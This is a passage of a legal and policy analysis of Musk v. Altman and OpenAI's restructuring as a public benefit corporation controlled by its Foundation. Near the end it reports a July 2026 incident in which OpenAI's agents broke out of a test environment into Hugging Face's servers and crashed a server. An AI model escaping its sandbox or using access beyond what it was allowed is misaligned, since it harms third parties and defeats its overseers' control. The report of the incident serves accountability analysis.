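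The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted the defendants, including Microsoft, to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman.

### The verdict on timing

The trust claim had a three-year time limit and Musk sued in August 2024, so he needed to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the breach before August 2021. The record in *Musk v. Altman* made that harder to show. Musk had suspected in 2017 that his co-founders were swindling him. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

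Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that most of the nonprofit's assets had moved. This was a reasonable argument, but Musk's 2020 remark is hard to reconcile with it.

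On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched. Her ruling that a donor may sue does not bind other courts.

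The time limit makes it hard for donors to sue successfully when a charity changes slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have pointed to capped profits and a nonprofit firmly in charge, and he might well have lost on the merits. By the time he had a stronger case, he had known about the change for years. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites the result as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

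Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what somebody knew and when. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only a new trial.

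California's attorney general has more time to sue than Musk had. State law allows that office ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so a claim about the 2019 transfer of assets could remain open until 2029. But such a suit is unlikely because California and Delaware agreed in 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, in exchange for concessions.

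## What did the public benefit corporation change?

The 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to choose the company's directors and a veto over safety decisions. The foundation gave up the general rule that the mission outranked profit, its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, and its special authority over AGI. OpenAI's first proposal would have left the foundation much weaker, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware deserve most of the credit for the stronger terms.

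### Three plans in ten months

OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024. The new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would make grants in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not even promised to make the old mission the PBC's stated public benefit. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed the plan, arguing that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they thought a company with profit motives would harm the public if it developed AGI.

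OpenAI changed its plan in May. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would control the PBC and become a significant shareholder in it, and that OpenAI had consulted civic leaders and the states of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the states' part as "engagement and prompting".

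The May promise left important details undecided, including whether the nonprofit's board could fire the PBC's directors, according to press reports that Not For Private Gain cited in a follow-up letter. The letter's larger objection was that the mission would lose the priority it had under the old operating agreement, because a PBC's directors have to balance it against shareholders' interests, whoever appoints them. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* also objects to this loss of priority.

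The version that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 partly meets the objection, because it restores the mission's priority for safety and security.

| | December 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the PBC's directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The nonprofit "in control", details open | The Foundation alone |
| Mission against profit | Directors balance them | Directors balance them | Mission only on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
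| The nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | "Significant", no figure | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Caps on investors' returns | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, if it issued no new shares. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity but had a right to everything above the caps. Whether it gained from the change depends on how likely returns were to exceed the caps, and OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the later caps. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed, when its job is to be willing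 to slow the company down.

The Foundation also lost its claim on AGI. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI technology, and the Foundation has only its general powers over directors and safety.

### How Delaware's PBC law works

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit, but the statute does not rank the three. If a new model would bring in $1 billion but also make fraud easier, the law would probably protect the directors whether they released it or held it back.

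PBC law gives directors who want to put the public first a good defence against angry shareholders, but it does little to make reluctant directors do so. Courts must treat directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

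Shareholders in a Delaware PBC can sue over how its board balances profit and the public good if they own enough stock. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. ProMarket therefore slightly overstates things when it says a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether it serves the public good.

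If the Foundation's 26% was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth $500 billion and 2% of it was worth $10 billion. Microsoft and a few other large investors could meet that threshold, but hardly any employee or small fund could. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock would be enough, because the threshold for a listed company is 2% or $2 million, whichever is lower. At the same valuation, that is 5,000 times less stock than before the listing, and forty people with $50,000 each could bring the case together.

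This would help the mission less than it seems. The directors would still have their generous legal protection, and the public still could not sue. People who buy shares on a stock exchange are more likely to complain about too little profit than too little public benefit. The threshold applies only to suits about balancing, so a shareholder with a few shares could still challenge an ordinary breach of loyalty, as in the Tesla pay case.

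In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, while OpenAI used it to make profit legitimate in an organisation that started with a mission. He thinks the resulting controls create "real friction" but "on the wrong triggers". The rules on lawsuits fit his description well because they give the right to sue to investors, whom the mission was never meant to serve.

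### The terms of October 2025

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% of the common stock. The Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lists actions that the PBC cannot take without the Foundation's written approval. These include changing its mission, selling material assets, issuing more Class N shares and, with some exceptions, creating other shares that can vote for directors.

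Other shareholders can interfere only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% of the stock against removal, they would need about 90% of all the other votes. If its stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so a removal would be more a warning to its directors than a change of control.

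On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is the closest the new company comes to the old rule, but neither the certificate nor the memorandum defines "safety and security" precisely. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

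The rule's legal basis is also untested. Delaware's statute requires PBC boards to balance three interests, while OpenAI's certificate requires its board to ignore two of them on certain questions. The memorandum relies on Section 141(a) of the corporation statute, which allows a certificate to vary the board's normal powers. An investor who lost money when OpenAI held back a model could argue that Section 141(a) does not allow a certificate to vary the balancing duty. The argument is not frivolous, but the investor would probably lose because OpenAI had announced the rule before the investor bought shares.

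The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

These terms bind OpenAI in different ways. The mission, the mission-only rule and the Class N rights are in the PBC's certificate, so they bind its directors under corporate law. The committee's approval right comes from an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and its authority within the Foundation comes from an unpublished board resolution of September 2024.

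Several other promises depend mainly on OpenAI's agreements with the states. OpenAI agreed that most PBC directors would be independent, that the PBC would publish a report on its mission every year, and that a second Foundation director would be off the PBC's board within a year. It also agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles by which the PBC pursues its mission. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival is therefore still a commitment to the states, but it is not in the certificate.

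California's memorandum is a signed contract that ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. Delaware set its terms as conditions of a Statement of No Objection. But the states did not get a veto over later changes. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in the Class N rights, and the attorney general would then have to decide whether to go to court.

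### Whether the Foundation really controls the company

The Foundation controls the PBC under the formal test Lipton described in her Tesla post, because it chooses the PBC's directors and can block major transactions. Lipton did not apply the test to OpenAI herself.

The practical test is harder to pass because the two boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a PBC director. If the PBC's board neglected the mission, the Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to remove themselves. They receive annual training on the duties of each role. This may help honest directors keep the roles apart, but it cannot make them impartial about their own decisions.

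Not For Private Gain concludes from this overlap that if most directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Class N shares chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI, which Musk was then trying to buy, was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a stronger criticism from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to do so in November 2023, but failed. Kolter has since testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his committee formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, that it caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody pushed back.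 Two delays are modest evidence, especially without their dates, lengths or reasons, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Foundation never uses its power.

Lévesque doubts that legal structure matters much. Her November 2026 report compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a PBC whose long-term benefit trust is meant to protect its mission. She argues that all three resolve conflicts in favour of "financial interest", because training and running AI systems costs so much that they must keep raising money. This is a good explanation of why OpenAI abandoned its profit caps, but a less convincing reason to ignore structure, since comparing three companies under the same financial pressure can't show how any of them would have behaved without its particular controls. The difference between the December 2024 plan and the final terms also suggests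 that outside enforcement can change the result.

Fried and Idan Reiter have the opposite worry, that a mission's guardians will use their power at investors' expense. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Several American states then sold their Unilever investments. When Unilever found a way to keep the ice cream on sale there, the board sued Unilever.

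A dispute under OpenAI's terms could be much more expensive, because a committee of the Foundation could stop the release of the company's main product. The risk could also grow. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. It would then have no money at risk in the company, which might free it to put safety first or make it careless with other people's investments.

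For now, the overlap between the boards makes such a clash unlikely. Foundation directors who also run the PBC will rarely surprise its investors, which is what the Foundation's critics complain about. OpenAI can't easily reassure both groups, because each additional director who serves only the mission makes the Foundation's control more effective but the shares a little riskier.

### The first year

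In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI on 20 terms of the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant on five, including the Class N rights and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance on another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked OpenAI as potentially noncompliant on the mission-only rule, the resources owed to the Foundation, and the independent majority on the PBC's board. The group has campaigned against the restructuring from the start, so its harsher grades are open to dispute. The eight presumptions are more informative because they show how little outsiders can check.

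Its main evidence on the mission-only rule is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the platform's servers. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this at the time.

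These facts suggest poor judgement, but they do not show that anyone put money ahead of the mission. They also show a gap in the rule, which governs what the PBC's directors may consider, although employees made many of the decisions that led to the attack. The committee is supposed to oversee those decisions, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of the body that can halt the PBC's releases.

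Even as a grantmaker, the Foundation has started slowly. It has $167 billion, according to *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a Slashdot repost of a *New York Times* report. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of its wealth.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge developers by results they can verify.

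Christiano does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's summary asks only for two directors who are not on the PBC's board. The Foundation now has 11 directors, so even if Christiano and Kolter vote together, they need four directors who also sit on the PBC's board to win a vote. They will have more influence on the safety committee, where Christiano's expertise should make it harder for management to dismiss questions.

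Two months earlier, OpenAI had added two bank CEOs, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a potential conflict of interest. Under the agreement, the PBC's own board decides which of its directors count as independent.

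OpenAI had already filed its first paperwork for a listing by July, according to Bracy and Aguilar. Their coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose what the Foundation's control could cost investors. The Foundation would keep that control after a listing, since the Class N rights last as long as it holds the shares, but the company would gain thousands of new owners with reason to resent those rights. The agreement with the states would also matter more. American stock exchanges normally exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from the rule that most directors must be independent, but OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware would still require an independent majority.

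California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state could make that allegation without the 2025 memorandum, which left its other legal rights intact. A claim under the memorandum would need evidence about the boards, such as proof that PBC directors had weighed revenue in a safety decision or that the committee had lost its right of approval. The attorney general, but not the public, can ask about both at the regular meetings that OpenAI promised to attend.
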